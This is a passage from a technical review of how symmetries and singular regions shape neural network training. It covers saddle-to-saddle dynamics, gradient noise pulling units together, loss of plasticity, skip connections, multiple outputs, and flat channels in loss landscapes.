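- in convolutional networks, the number of distinct kernels;
- in attention models, the number of active heads.

In simulations of six architectures, training first stalled at a solution that needs only one unit and then reached one that needs two. The saddles on the way had silent, proportional or linearly dependent units. None of these saddles lay on the lines of split units that Fukumizu and Amari found, which require no special property of the activation function.

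### Ordered signals and unequal starts

An invariant set produces a plateau only if training comes close to it. Zhang and colleagues identify two ways this can happen in two-layer networks.

In a linear network, the cause is the data. Let $s_1\ge s_2\ge\dots$ be the singular values of the correlation matrix between targets and inputs, which measure the strengths of the separate signals in the data. Near zero, the weights of every unit grow along the $k$-th singular direction like $e^{s_kt}$. By the time the strongest component has grown from $\epsilon$ to order 1, the $k$-th has a size of about

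$$\epsilon^{\,1-s_k/s_1}.$$

For $\epsilon=0.001$, this is 0.03 if the second signal is half as strong as the first. All the units then point in nearly the same direction, and the network behaves as if it had one unit. If the second signal is 90% as strong, its component has already reached 0.5, so there is no separate one-unit stage.

When a unit's output before the outgoing weight is quadratic in its other weights, unequal starting weights are enough to make one unit active while many others still output almost nothing. The simplest equation for this kind of growth is $\dot v=v^2$, for which $1/v$ falls at a constant rate. If two units start at 0.010 and 0.009, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1. If both start a hundred times smaller, the second is only at 0.0009 by then. In the linear case, the two units would have kept their ratio of 0.9 throughout.

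Linear self-attention, which is attention without the softmax, belongs to the quadratic case because each head multiplies a query by a key. Zhang and colleagues compared it with a linear network on data with three signal strengths.

| Change | Linear network | Linear self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| More units or heads | Little effect | Shorter plateaus |
| Signals closer in strength | Shorter plateaus | Shorter plateaus |
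| All signals equally strong | Only the plateau at the start remains | Later plateaus remain |

Symmetry creates the intermediate saddles in both models, but in the linear network training stalls at them only if the signals have different strengths. In the attention model, random differences between heads can produce stages even when the signals are equal. The first plateau comes from multiplying small weights, so it occurs even in a chain with one unit per layer, which has no redundant units. The data affect the plateau's length through $\Gamma$.

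The later plateaus can also occur when the initial weights are large. Zhang and colleagues gave a linear network large initial weights of low rank, which lie near an invariant set but far from any saddle. The loss fell quickly at first and then went through plateaus. Large random weights are almost never near such a set, and networks that start from them generally train without stages.

In a tanh network with small initial weights, the units' incoming weights first become proportional to one another, as in a linear network, because tanh is nearly linear around zero. But tanh units with proportional incoming weights do not combine into one tanh unit, so the network is not near an invariant set. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not train from saddle to saddle in general. This is compatible with the escape law, which applies to tanh networks only until the weights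 move away from zero.

### Alternating alignment and growth

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, turn the picture into an algorithm that predicts when each drop in the loss occurs and how large it is. They divide the hidden units of a two-layer network into active units, which shape the output, and dormant units, whose weights are still close to zero. Let $r(x)$ be the error that the active units leave. A dormant unit with weights $\theta$ and output $f_\theta(x)$ has the utility

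$$U(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[f_\theta(x)\,r(x)],$$

the correlation between its output and that error. Dormant units hardly change the error, so each one climbs its own utility independently of the others.

Let $\kappa$ be the lowest order at which the utility depends on the weights near zero, and let $\bar U$ be the utility of the unit's direction, scaled to length 1. The length of $\theta$ then grows according to

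$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\|\theta\|=\kappa\,\|\theta\|^{\kappa-2}\,\bar U,$$

and the direction turns at a rate with the same factor $\|\theta\|^{\kappa-2}$. Turning to a good direction takes a roughly fixed amount of this motion, while growing from $\epsilon$ to 1 takes an amount proportional to $\log(1/\epsilon)$. A unit that starts small enough is therefore well aligned before it is large enough to affect the loss.

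Once a unit is aligned, $\bar U$ is constant, and the equation gives the same waiting times as for the chain of weights, with $\kappa$ in place of $r$. The waiting time is of order $\log(1/\epsilon)$ for a linear unit, which has $\kappa=2$, and of order $1/\epsilon$ for an attention head with one vector each for query, key and value, which has $\kappa=3$. The first dormant unit to reach length 1 becomes active. Training then minimises the loss over all the active units together, which changes the error and gives the remaining dormant units a new utility to increase.

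In a linear attention model that learns regression from examples in its input, the algorithm predicts that the heads learn the input directions in order of decreasing variance. Kunin and colleagues also apply it to addition modulo $p$, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock face. They encode each number as a cyclic shift of a template vector, and a network with quadratic activations must output the template shifted by the sum. They show that the network learns the template's frequencies one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest Fourier coefficient.

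Their simulation used $p=20$, 18 hidden units and a template with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5. Learning a frequency lowers the loss by the square of its coefficient divided by $p$, so the predicted loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The simulated network learned the three frequencies in this order, and its output followed the algorithm closely. For dormant units of a given size, the lower bound on the wait for a frequency is inversely proportional to the cube of its coefficient, so halving the coefficient makes the bound eight times as long.

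The analysis of this task assumes for simplicity that all the units for one frequency become active at the same moment. Kunin and colleagues prove that their algorithm matches gradient flow in the limit of small weights only for diagonal linear networks, in which each coefficient of a linear model is a product of two weights. For fully connected linear networks, they conjecture that the rank rises by one at a time, and their simulations support this. They point out that real loss curves often show no visible steps. Many small steps at different times could add up to a smooth curve, but the theory would then be hard to test from the loss alone.

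### Later saddles in deep networks

The invariant sets exist at any depth, but proving that training follows them is harder in deep networks. Rawal and DeWeese's analysis ends at the first escape, when the small layers are no longer small. The weights in those layers may still be tiny along some directions, and Rawal and DeWeese suggest that these directions could cause further delays when the network begins to fit the nonlinear part of the target.

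Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2026), in *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, study the directions in which the weights of deep ReLU networks move away from zero. In the best of these directions, the largest singular value of layer $\ell$'s weight matrix is at least $\ell^{1/4}$ times any of the matrix's other singular values. This guaranteed factor is only 2 at the sixteenth layer, so the result establishes a mild preference for low rank but does not prove that the network behaves as if it had one unit per layer.

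Kumar and Haupt (2025), in *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit*, extend this analysis to saddles where some hidden units are active and the others have only zero weights. They consider networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights, such as ReLU networks without biases. If gradient flow starts close enough to such a saddle, it stays nearby for a long time. During that time the small weights remain small but settle into a fixed direction, as they do when all weights start near zero.

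The behavior after the escape is known only from experiments. In Kumar and Haupt's runs, the weights moved to another saddle with silent units, and most of the units that were silent before the escape stayed silent until the weights reached it. They say it is an open problem to prove that deep networks continue this way throughout training.

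## How gradient noise pulls training toward redundant weights

The results so far mostly concern gradient flow, which follows the exact average gradient. In practice, each update uses a small batch of examples, which adds a random error to the gradient. This noise can pull nearby weights toward values that a symmetry leaves fixed, although Fukumizu and Amari expected it to help weights leave the overlap line.

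### Noise that fades near a symmetric point

Identical hidden units get identical gradients from every training example. When two units differ by a small amount $x$, each example changes $x$ by an amount proportional to $x$, so the noise multiplies $x$ by a random factor instead of adding a random amount to it.

Suppose each step multiplies $x$ by 1.5 or by 0.6 with equal probability. The average factor is 1.05, so the mean of $x$ grows about 130-fold in 100 steps, but only because a few runs become very large. A typical run has 50 steps of each kind. Since $1.5\times0.6=0.9$, it ends at $0.9^{50}\approx0.005$ times its starting value.

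In continuous time the equation is

$$dx=a\,x\,dt+s\,x\,dW,$$

where $a$ is the rate at which the average force drives $x$ away from zero, $s$ is the strength of the noise, and $dW$ is a random Gaussian increment with variance $dt$. Expanding the logarithm to second order gives $d\log x=dx/x-\tfrac12(dx/x)^2$. The square averages to $s^2dt$, so $\log x$ drifts at the rate

$$a-\tfrac12s^2 .$$

If $s^2>2a$, $x$ collapses to zero even when the average force is repulsive.

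Chen, Kunin and colleagues (2023), in *Stochastic Collapse*, illustrate this with a loss that has a maximum at $x=0$ and minima at $\pm\sqrt a$. The force is $ax-x^3$ and the noise is again $s\,x$. Starting from a positive value, $x$ has the long-run density

$$p(x)\propto x^{2a/s^2-2}\,e^{-x^2/s^2}.$$

For $s^2<a$, the density peaks at $\sqrt{a-s^2}$, which is closer to zero than the minimum of the loss. For $s^2$ between $a$ and $2a$, the density is infinite at zero, but the probability is still spread out. For $s^2\ge 2a$, the integral of the density diverges and all the probability is concentrated at zero, the maximum of the loss. Simulations showed a sudden transition at the predicted noise level.

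### Signal against noise in a hidden unit

The linear unit $y=abx$ shows how these quantities depend on the training settings. Let $\Gamma=\mathbb{E}[yx]$ be positive, let $\tau^2$ be the variance of $yx$ across examples, $\eta$ the learning rate and $B$ the batch size. Near $a=b=0$, the sum $a+b$ follows the equation above with growth rate $\Gamma$ and $s^2=\eta\tau^2/B$. The difference $a-b$ shrinks. The logarithm of the sum therefore drifts at the rate

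$$\Gamma-\frac{\eta\tau^2}{2B}.$$

With $\eta=0.1$, $B=1$ and $\tau=1$, the unit never learns a signal weaker than 0.05. It learns a signal of 0.1, but the starting plateau typically lasts about twice as long as it would without noise. With batches of 32, the threshold falls to about 0.0016. Chen and colleagues prove a similar threshold for a single smooth unit trained with random noise on its labels.

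In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks*, Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) found the milder effect in simulations. A six-layer linear network still learned the five signals in its data from strongest to weakest, but it took longer to learn each one than it did with the exact gradient.

The one-dimensional rule changes for units with many weights. If $x$ is a vector with $k$ components and the noise is equally strong in all directions, the logarithm of its length drifts at the rate $a+\tfrac12(k-2)s^2$. Noise attracts for $k=1$, has no effect on this rate for $k=2$ and repels for larger $k$. *Percolation Dynamics in Optimization* (Ramachandran and Sra, 2026) derives the same limit, beyond which the average gradient or weight decay must supply the inward pull. Two tanh units with ten inputs can differ in 11 directions, so noise of this kind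 would push them apart. Real gradient noise is much stronger in some directions than in others, and the noise attracts only if enough of it lies along the line that joins the units.

### Noise along a set of equivalent weights

Noise also moves weights along curves where the function stays the same. Arditi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the identity*, explain this with a correction for finite step size. To first order, stochastic gradient descent behaves like gradient flow on the loss plus $\eta/4$ times the average squared length of the batch gradient. At a perfect fit to data with noise variance $\sigma^2$, each example's gradient is the output gradient times the noise, so the added term is

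$$\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{4B}\,\operatorname{tr}G .$$

The trace of $G$ is the sum of its eigenvalues. Noise thus favours weights at which the predictions are least sensitive to changes.

For the linear unit with target product $ab=1$, the trace is $a^2+b^2$, which is about 100 at $(10,\,0.1)$ and 2 at $(1,1)$. Arditi and colleagues trained a one-dimensional version of their network, which is equivalent to this unit, and observed the weights reaching the curve $ab=1$ quickly and then drifting to $(1,1)$ or $(-1,-1)$, neither of which has redundant weights. If the target product is zero, the same term acts like weight decay of strength $\eta\sigma^2/(2B)$, and the weights move along the cross $ab=0$ to $a=b=0$, where $G$ has rank zero.

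The effect therefore depends on how a network parametrises its functions. Arditi and colleagues trained a two-layer linear network to reproduce its input. The network had skip connections, which pass each layer's input on unchanged, so setting all weights to zero solves the task. Without weight decay, however, training generally did not find that solution. When they wrote each weight matrix as a product of two matrices, training drove all the weights to zero, because the gradient noise vanishes there. *Deep Weight Factorization* (2025) proves that when each single weight is written as a product, its factors stay at zero once they are all zero.

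The correction also applies to the overlap line of two tanh units at the best one-unit fit, where the average gradient is zero. With remaining error $e$, the average squared gradient there is

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^2\left(2\tanh^2(w\cdot x)+(v_1^2+v_2^2)\,|x|^2\,\mathrm{sech}^4(w\cdot x)\right)\right].$$

Since $v_1+v_2$ is fixed on the line, this is smallest at $v_1=v_2$. Noise should therefore equalise the outgoing weights, moving the units toward the middle of the line and away from the boundaries where one outgoing weight is zero and a trajectory can escape.

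Sato, Tsutsui and Fujiwara (2020) had already shown this in *Noise-induced degeneration in online learning*, where they trained two tanh units on the target $2\tanh(x)-\tanh(4x)$, with one new input per step and no label noise. The average gradient brought the incoming weights together within about 10,000 steps. By 30,000 steps the outgoing weights had also become nearly equal, which does not happen under exact gradient descent. With input variance 1, about 20% of the runs were still in this state after 100,000 steps.

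This explains both effects of noise. Noise keeps separating the units while their outgoing weights differ, which may move them to an exit, but it stops separating them once those weights are equal.

Sato and colleagues also found that the average time to leave the trapping region was shortest at an input variance of about 0.07 and longer at smaller and larger variances. They interpret this as an optimal noise level, but the input variance also changes the average gradient. With very small inputs, tanh is almost linear and the units have little to distinguish them, which would slow escape even if the noise stayed the same. Varying the batch size at a fixed input variance would better isolate the effect of noise.

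### Merged units in larger networks

In 2023, Chen and colleagues looked for collapse in two image classifiers, VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100. They replaced ReLU with the smooth activation GELU and compared all pairs of units within each layer. Several layers contained large clusters of units that shared nearly the same incoming and outgoing weights. In VGG-16, the share of distinct units fell sharply where the number of channels doubles from 256 to 512.

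Larger learning rates generally left fewer distinct units, as the theory predicts. Batch size had no such simple effect, although halving it should strengthen the noise as much as doubling the learning rate. Both theories treat steps as small, and a higher learning rate also changes training in ways unrelated to noise. The clusters are good evidence that units merge, but weaker evidence that gradient noise is the main cause.

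Ramachandran and Sra extended the analysis to Adam and AdamW, a variant that adds weight decay. They measured a trapping condition for pairs of feed-forward units in a transformer learning modular arithmetic. The condition held at 50–62% of the checkpoints, and the average drift brought the units together at 63–74% of them. They found that weight decay also drives the merging, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of gradient noise. The training also used dropout, which randomly switches units off and so treats identical units differently.

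They also found that architecture affects how units merge. They trained a flat layer and a network that arranges the same units in a binary tree, both with weight decay. With 32 units, the tree merged into a single cluster in 47% of runs, sometimes by joining two halves at once, while the flat layer stopped at two clusters.

### Does training sample from the Bayesian posterior?

A Bayesian posterior also concentrates on degenerate weights, because among equally good fits it gives the most probability to those with the lowest learning coefficient. If the weights found by stochastic gradient descent were distributed like the posterior, the learning coefficient would predict which solutions training finds. Otherwise, predicting them would require a separate theory of which solutions training can reach.

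In *Degeneracies are sticky for SGD*, Corlouer and Mace compared the two on losses with one or two parameters. The models were linear in the input and polynomial in the parameters, and the labels were noisy.

| Minima of the loss | Where training ended | Where the posterior concentrates |
|---|---|---|
| One sharp, one degenerate | The degenerate one, if the learning rate was high enough | The degenerate one |
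| Two degenerate, one more so | Runs starting at the less degenerate one stayed there | The more degenerate one |
| A valley with curved sides leading to a more degenerate point | The more degenerate point | The more degenerate point |
| The same, but with sides flat to second order | Spread along the valley | The more degenerate point |

The trace of $G$ explains the difference between the last two rows. In the valley with curved sides, moving the weights across the valley changes the output at first order. Noise keeps pushing the weights off the floor, and the gradient returns them slightly closer to the degenerate point. In the other valley, the output changes only at second order, so the gradient and its noise both vanish on the floor and the weights stop moving. Corlouer and Mace call degenerate directions "sticky" for this reason. They found that the learning rate and the sharpness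 of the starting minimum affected escape much more than batch size did.

Training and the posterior can also favor the same final point but have different distributions. For the linear unit with target zero, $K=a^2b^2$ up to a constant factor. In the part of the unit square where $K<10^{-6}$, about 58% of the area has $a$ or $b$ above 0.1. A posterior based on a million observations is therefore still spread along the cross, while label noise shrinks the weights exponentially toward the crossing. The speed of this shrinkage depends on $\eta/B$, which does not enter the posterior.

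In *Almost Bayesian*, Hennick and De Baerdemacker (2025) propose a weaker correspondence. They model late training as diffusion through a porous material, with the learning coefficient controlling how slowly the weights spread. The long-run distribution is then locally a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to some power. This allows for solutions that training cannot easily reach. But the derivation assumes large batches and treats the noise as constant within a region. It therefore leaves out how the noise fades near a symmetric point, so the result cannot show whether collapse follows the posterior.

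### Better generalisation or lost capacity

Collapse can improve generalisation by keeping a network from learning weak signals. Chen and colleagues show this in a two-layer linear student network trained on noisy data from a linear teacher. When the gradient has noise of amplitude $\zeta$, the student never learns a signal weaker than $\eta\zeta^2/2$. The weakest signals in a finite data set come mostly from noise, so leaving them out lowers the test error.

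Lowering the learning rate makes zero repel these weights again, but the closer they are to zero, the longer they take to grow. The image classifiers' training loss and test accuracy had levelled off after 10,000 steps at a learning rate of 0.1, but staying at that rate for longer before dropping to 0.01 gave better final accuracy and fewer distinct units. Both trends fit the theory, though they do not prove that one caused the other.

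The benefit may depend on seeing the same data repeatedly. Corlouer and colleagues cite experiments by Vyas and colleagues (2024) in which networks saw fresh data at every step. Convolutional networks and transformers that switched from high to low noise converged to the same solution as those trained with low noise throughout. Overfitting is much less likely with fresh data, so suppressing weak signals helps less.

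Redundant weights become a problem when the task changes. A trained network can learn new tasks worse than a freshly initialised one, an effect researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World*, Joudaki, Lanzillotta and colleagues (2025) attribute it to units that duplicate other units and to frozen units, whose activation has gone flat for every input. They trained several architectures on a sequence of 40 image classification tasks. As the share of frozen or duplicate units rose, training accuracy on new tasks fell.

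In one experiment, trained networks were widened by duplicating their units, then trained further to test whether the copies could separate. Neither stochastic gradient descent nor Adam separated them. Adding independent noise to the gradient did, because unlike batch noise, it pushes identical units in different directions. In fully connected networks, a single step with noise at 1% of the gradient's size was enough to start the separation. In vision transformers, the copies also separated, but their weights stayed close to each other.

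Units that merge through ordinary training can still separate, because they never become exactly equal. In a six-unit model, Ramachandran and Sra changed the task after 3,000 steps, and merged units split again. If the new task drives two units apart exponentially at rate $a$, a gap of $10^{-6}$ takes about $14/a$ to grow to order 1, while a gap of 0.01 takes about $4.6/a$. A longer first task leaves a smaller gap and so delays learning on the next task, but the delay grows only with the logarithm of the gap's inverse.

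Frozen units need a different remedy, since their incoming weights receive no gradient. *Preserving Plasticity in Continual Learning via Dynamical Isometry* (2026) proposes a penalty that makes each layer roughly preserve the length of its inputs and can revive ReLU units that have stopped responding. Joudaki and colleagues leave open whether a network that recovers from collapse can find solutions as good as a freshly initialised one can.

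## Whether large networks are slowed by these singularities

Most of the exact results on overlapping and eliminated units come from networks with two hidden units and one output. Researchers disagree about how much these results explain in larger networks. In *Skip Connections Eliminate Singularities*, Orhan and Pitkow (2017) argued that singularities hamper the training of deep networks, and that skip connections help partly by removing them. Amari and colleagues (2018), however, argued that connecting hidden units to more than one output already removes the attracting part of the singular region, so singularities are not a serious problem in large networks.

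### What a skip connection removes

With the skip connections that Orhan and Pitkow studied, unit $i$ computes $h_i=\varphi(w_i\cdot x)+x_i$. If two such units have the same incoming weights $w$, together they contribute

$$v_1h_1+v_2h_2=(v_1+v_2)\,\varphi(w\cdot x)+v_1x_1+v_2x_2$$

to a single output. Without the skip connection only the sum $v_1+v_2$ matters. With it, $v_1$ and $v_2$ each have their own effect. Similarly, a unit whose incoming weights are all zero still passes on $x_i$, so its outgoing weight still matters.

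On these grounds, Orhan and Pitkow say that skip connections eliminate the singularities of nonlinear networks. This claim is too strong for networks with a single output, because the derivatives with respect to the two sets of incoming weights, $v_1x\varphi'$ and $v_2x\varphi'$, are still proportional, so $G$ keeps $n$ of its $n+1$ null directions. With ten inputs, skip connections raise the rank of $G$ at an overlap from 11 to 12, out of a possible 22.

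The position of the skip connection also matters. In a standard residual network or a transformer, it goes around a block of two or more layers, and the block computes something like $x+\sum_i v_i\varphi(w_i\cdot x)$, where each $v_i$ is now a vector. The hidden units have no skip connections of their own, so if two of them share incoming weights, the output depends on $v_1$ and $v_2$ only through their sum, as in a plain network. The image classifiers in which Chen and colleagues found clusters of merged units included a residual network.

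### Experiments on deep fully connected networks

Orhan and Pitkow trained networks with 20 hidden layers of 128 ReLU units to sort CIFAR-100 images into broad classes. They compared a plain network, a residual network with skip connections between adjacent layers, and a "hyper-residual" network with further fixed connections from all earlier hidden layers. Each network had 709,652 trainable weights. Over 50 runs, the hyper-residual network learned fastest and the plain one slowest. Early in training, the plain network also had the largest estimated share of near-zero Hessian eigenvalues and the hyper-residual network the smallest. This order began to reverse as accuracy levelled off.

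The eigenvalue estimate is a weak measure of singularity. The networks were too large to compute every eigenvalue, so Orhan and Pitkow fitted a curve to the first four moments of the distribution. Their fitting procedure always put at least 99.9% of the eigenvalues in a narrow peak at zero, which leaves at most about 710 for the rest of the curve. The moments depend mostly on the largest eigenvalues. In a plain deep network, gradients shrink as they pass back from the output to the early layers (the vanishing gradient problem), which lowers the curvature along those layers' weights. Such a network looks more degenerate even if no two units overlap. Exact eigenvalues for networks with 4,852 weights confirmed that plain networks are more degenerate than residual ones, but the difference could still come from vanishing gradients rather than overlapping units.

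A second experiment trained 100 plain networks with the same architecture of 30 hidden layers. Compared with the ten that trained best, the ten that trained worst had smaller and more strongly correlated incoming weights, and their hidden units' outputs were closer to linearly dependent. This links poor training to closeness to the singularities but doesn't show which causes the other, since a network that learns slowly may have small, similar weights because it has learned little.

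Changing the singularities directly is a better test. Orhan and Pitkow gave each unit in a plain network a random target for its bias and penalised departures from it. This improved training, whereas pulling every bias towards zero did not. They chose the mean and standard deviation of the targets by random search. The best values for CIFAR-10 were a mean of 0.51 and a standard deviation of 0.96, which gives units clearly different biases. For CIFAR-100 they were 0.91 and 0.03. Targets this similar barely distinguish the units, so the gain on CIFAR-100 probably came from the positive mean, which keeps ReLU units switched on. That result supports a role for silent units more than for overlapping ones.

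They also replaced the identity skip connection with other fixed matrices. A random orthogonal matrix worked slightly better than the identity, and accuracy fell as more of the matrix's columns became copies of each other. To rule out vanishing gradients as the cause, they built matrices whose columns were correlated but whose eigenvalues all had absolute value 1. Gradients did not vanish in these networks, yet accuracy still fell as the correlation rose.

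This is their best evidence, but the lower accuracy could come from a distorted signal rather than from units that are harder to tell apart. A matrix with eigenvalues of size 1 preserves lengths only if its columns are orthogonal. Otherwise it stretches some directions and shrinks others, and the distortion can build up over 30 layers.

### Rival explanations of skip connections

Skip connections clearly help with vanishing gradients. At the start of training, gradients kept their size across the layers of the residual network but decayed quickly in the plain network and the network with bias targets. Adding one batch normalisation layer in the middle of the network with bias targets brought its accuracy close to that of the residual network. Orhan and Pitkow accept that skip connections have more than one benefit.

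Skip connections may also help by giving training a better starting point. In a linear network this is their only benefit, because a layer with weights $W$ and a skip connection computes $(W+I)x$, which only moves the singularities to other values of $W$. To test whether this explains the benefit in ReLU networks, Orhan and Pitkow subtracted the identity matrix from the initial weights, which in a linear layer would cancel the skip connection exactly. The ReLU network trained only slightly worse, so they concluded that good initialisation alone cannot explain the benefit.

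However, the subtraction does not cancel the skip connection in a ReLU layer. With zero biases, as in their networks at the start, the layer computes

$$\max(0,\,Wx-x)+x=\max(x,\,Wx),$$

taken unit by unit, whereas a plain layer computes $\max(0,Wx)$. Each unit still passes on at least its input, which explains why gradients did not vanish in this network either. The test therefore leaves the initialisation account largely standing.

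In 2017, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed another explanation, that the gradients of deep plain networks lose their spatial structure and that skip connections preserve it by making the network more linear. Orhan and Pitkow regard this as a separate problem and leave open how much each contributes. Their experiments make it plausible that singularities slow deep networks, but none of them changes the singularities without also changing the flow of signals and gradients.

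### Why several outputs remove the trap

Amari and colleagues considered two hidden units connected to $m$ outputs. Let $v_i\varphi(w\cdot x)$ be the $i$-th output of the best one-unit fit and $e_i$ its remaining error, and define

$$g_i=\mathbb{E}[e_i\,\varphi'(w\cdot x)\,x].$$

At the best fit, the derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is zero, so $\sum_i v_ig_i=0$. With one output, this means $g_1=0$, the condition that made every way of splitting the unit a critical point. The individual $g_i$ are generally nonzero when there are several outputs, because only their weighted sum has to be zero.

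We split the unit into two copies and give the first a share $\lambda_i$ of the outgoing weight to output $i$. The derivative of the loss with respect to the first copy's incoming weights is $-\sum_i\lambda_iv_ig_i$. If the shares differ between outputs, this derivative is generally not zero, and the copies start to separate at once.

Amari and colleagues reach the same conclusion using their coordinates. The weighted average that cancelled the first-order terms for one output fails for $m$ outputs, because a single averaging coefficient would have to satisfy $m$ equations. They infer that no attracting region appears and that trajectories pass through the overlap at finite speed. The power-law slowdown for a target that needs only one unit should also disappear, because separating the units now changes the outputs at first order.

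The equations do have a solution if every output has the same share, so a line of critical points survives. To see whether it attracts, start from equal shares of one half. Let $u=w_2-w_1$ be a small difference in incoming weights, and move an amount $\delta_i$ of the outgoing weight to output $i$ from the first copy to the second. To leading order in each term, the loss changes by

$$\Delta L=-\sum_i\delta_i\,g_i\cdot u-\tfrac18\sum_i v_i\,u^{T}H_iu,\qquad H_i=\mathbb{E}[e_i\,\varphi''(w\cdot x)\,xx^{T}].$$

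With one output, only the second sum appears, and it can make the point a local minimum. The first sum changes sign with $\delta$, and no term in $\delta^2$ offsets it. If any $g_i$ is nonzero, taking $\delta$ much larger than $u$, with the right sign, therefore lowers the loss, so the point is a saddle.

Skip connections and additional outputs remove different null directions of $G$. The table lists the number of null directions for two tanh units with ten inputs and the same incoming weights. In the rows with two outputs, the units' outgoing weight vectors are not parallel.

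| Network | Weights | Null directions at the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| One output | 22 | 11 |
| One output, skip connections into the hidden units | 22 | 10 |
| Two outputs | 24 | 2 |
| Two outputs, skip connections into the hidden units | 24 | 0 |

### From traps to saddles

A saddle can still cause a plateau. With one input and equal shares, let $c$ be the rate at which the copies would merge if every $g_i$ were zero, and let $s$ be the length of the vector $(g_1,\dots,g_m)$. Linearising gradient flow gives a separation that grows at the rate

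$$r=\tfrac12\left(\sqrt{c^2+4s^2}-c\right).$$

This is positive whenever $s$ is, but for small $s$ it is only about $s^2/c$. If $s$ is a tenth of $c$, the units separate about 100 times more slowly than they would merge in the one-output case. When the outputs require almost the same thing of the hidden units, $s$ is small and they behave much like one output. A classifier with two softmax outputs is an exact example, because its two errors are always opposite. This means $g_1=-g_2$, and the condition on the weighted sum generally forces both to be zero.

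The simulation by Amari and colleagues fits this picture. When they gave their network with 1,000 inputs a second output, the overlap no longer rose during training, but a somewhat milder plateau remained. They attribute the plateau to ordinary saddle points with very small eigenvalues, which are common in high-dimensional models. In their abstract, they say that large networks escape serious slowdowns because the attractors disappear. But the simulated network had only two hidden units, so the case for large networks rests on the algebra. The analysis also does not cover ReLU.

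In a deep network, the units of the next layer take the place of the outputs. *Non-attracting Regions of Local Minima in Deep and Wide Neural Networks* (Petzka and Sminchisescu, 2018) derives the conditions under which copying a hidden unit gives a local minimum. Besides the usual condition on the curvature, a matrix corresponding to the $g_i$ must be zero. This matrix has one entry for each pair of a unit in the previous layer and a unit in the next. If both layers have 100 units, it has 10,000 entries, but the smaller network being at a critical point gives only 100 equations. When the matrix is not zero, copying the unit gives a saddle.

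Petzka and Sminchisescu also showed that exceptions exist at any width. They generated 20 examples from a network with two hidden layers of five units. A network with one unit per hidden layer, trained on these examples, reached a local minimum with a total loss of 4.817. They then added 20 copies of each hidden unit to its layer. The larger network could have fit the data exactly, yet none of 5,000 random directions from the new point lowered the loss. All units in a hidden layer of this network have identical incoming weights, and they consider it vanishingly unlikely that training from a proper initialisation would end there.

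The argument does not cover one ordinary case, the last hidden layer of a network with a single output. That layer always meets the extra condition, so regression networks can still have attracting overlaps there.

### How the data hide or reveal a plateau

Researchers reported plateaus in many practical problems in the 1990s but now seldom see them. Yoshida and Okada (2020), in *Data-Dependence of Plateau Phenomenon in Learning with Neural Network*, studied whether the data explain this change. They analyzed a network with two hidden units learning from a teacher network of the same size, with all outgoing weights fixed at 1. In the limit of many inputs, they reduced training to a small set of equations for the overlaps between weight vectors. The inputs affect these equations only through the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix, which measure how much the data vary in each direction.

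Yoshida and Okada first set all the eigenvalues equal and varied their shared value. Smaller eigenvalues gave a longer plateau at a lower loss. The plateau's length grew faster than in inverse proportion to the eigenvalue, which is the rate at which a linear network would slow down. They then set half the eigenvalues to one value above 1 and half to one value below, keeping the mean at 1. Widening the gap between the two values shortened the plateau. A plausible reason is that the units separate first along the directions in which the data vary most, so the plateau can end before they separate along the others.

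Most real data have widely spread eigenvalues, as Mao found for vision, language and audio, and this spread could explain why plateaus have become rare. But data sets also differ in the size of their inputs, which complicates the explanation. The mean eigenvalue is about 15.9 for Iris, a small data set of flower measurements, and 0.112 for MNIST. Yoshida and Okada point out that an MNIST run with no visible plateau may be on a very long, very low one.

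Their model describes a saddle, not a Milnor attractor. Since all outgoing weights are fixed at the same value, the weights cannot drift along the overlap line, and the units leave it by separating. Increasing the number of inputs from $10^5$ to $10^7$ made the initial difference between the units about ten times smaller but lengthened the plateau only slightly, as expected for exponential escape from a saddle.

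### Biases and channels to infinity

In *Flat Channels to Infinity in Neural Loss Landscapes*, Martinelli, van Meegen and colleagues (2025) measured how often training ends on an attracting segment of the overlap line when the theory allows it. They studied networks with two inputs, one output and one to five hidden units, and solved gradient flow numerically from 100 to 1,600 random starts, depending on network size. In networks without biases, 10–30% of runs ended with duplicate units on such a segment. The traps that Fukumizu and Amari found are therefore easy to reach in small networks.

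Adding biases removed almost all of the traps. A bias adds a row and a column to the matrix $H$, so for a single input $H$ goes from one number to a two-by-two matrix. The eigenvalues of that matrix can have opposite signs, in which case no part of the line attracts. This makes traps rarer but does not by itself explain why they almost vanished, and Martinelli and colleagues give no general proof. Practical networks usually have biases, so biases may matter as much as the number of outputs.

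The same study found another kind of flat region. Along what Martinelli and colleagues call a channel to infinity, two units' incoming weights approach each other while their outgoing weights grow without bound in opposite directions. Let the incoming weights be $w\pm\epsilon\Delta$, where $\Delta$ has length 1, and the outgoing weights $\tfrac c2\pm\tfrac{a}{2\epsilon}$. As $\epsilon$ tends to zero, the pair computes

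$$c\,\varphi(w\cdot x)+a\,(\Delta\cdot x)\,\varphi'(w\cdot x).$$

As the two units become identical, their large opposite weights magnify the small difference between them into a derivative of the activation function, so together they compute something that one unit cannot. The second term is a gated linear unit, a linear function of the input multiplied by a factor that switches it on or off.

Near the end of a channel, the loss exceeds its limit by an amount proportional to $\epsilon^2$, and the slope along the channel is proportional to $\epsilon^3$. Under gradient flow the outgoing weights then grow like $t^{1/4}$ and the excess loss falls like $t^{-1/2}$, so reducing the excess a hundredfold takes 10,000 times as long. Ordinary gradient descent stops making progress even earlier, because the largest Hessian eigenvalue grows like $1/\epsilon^2$ and training with learning rate $\eta$ becomes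 unstable once that eigenvalue exceeds $2/\eta$. The smallest gap training can reach is therefore proportional to $\sqrt\eta$. Such a run looks as if it has settled in a flat local minimum unless the weights are checked.

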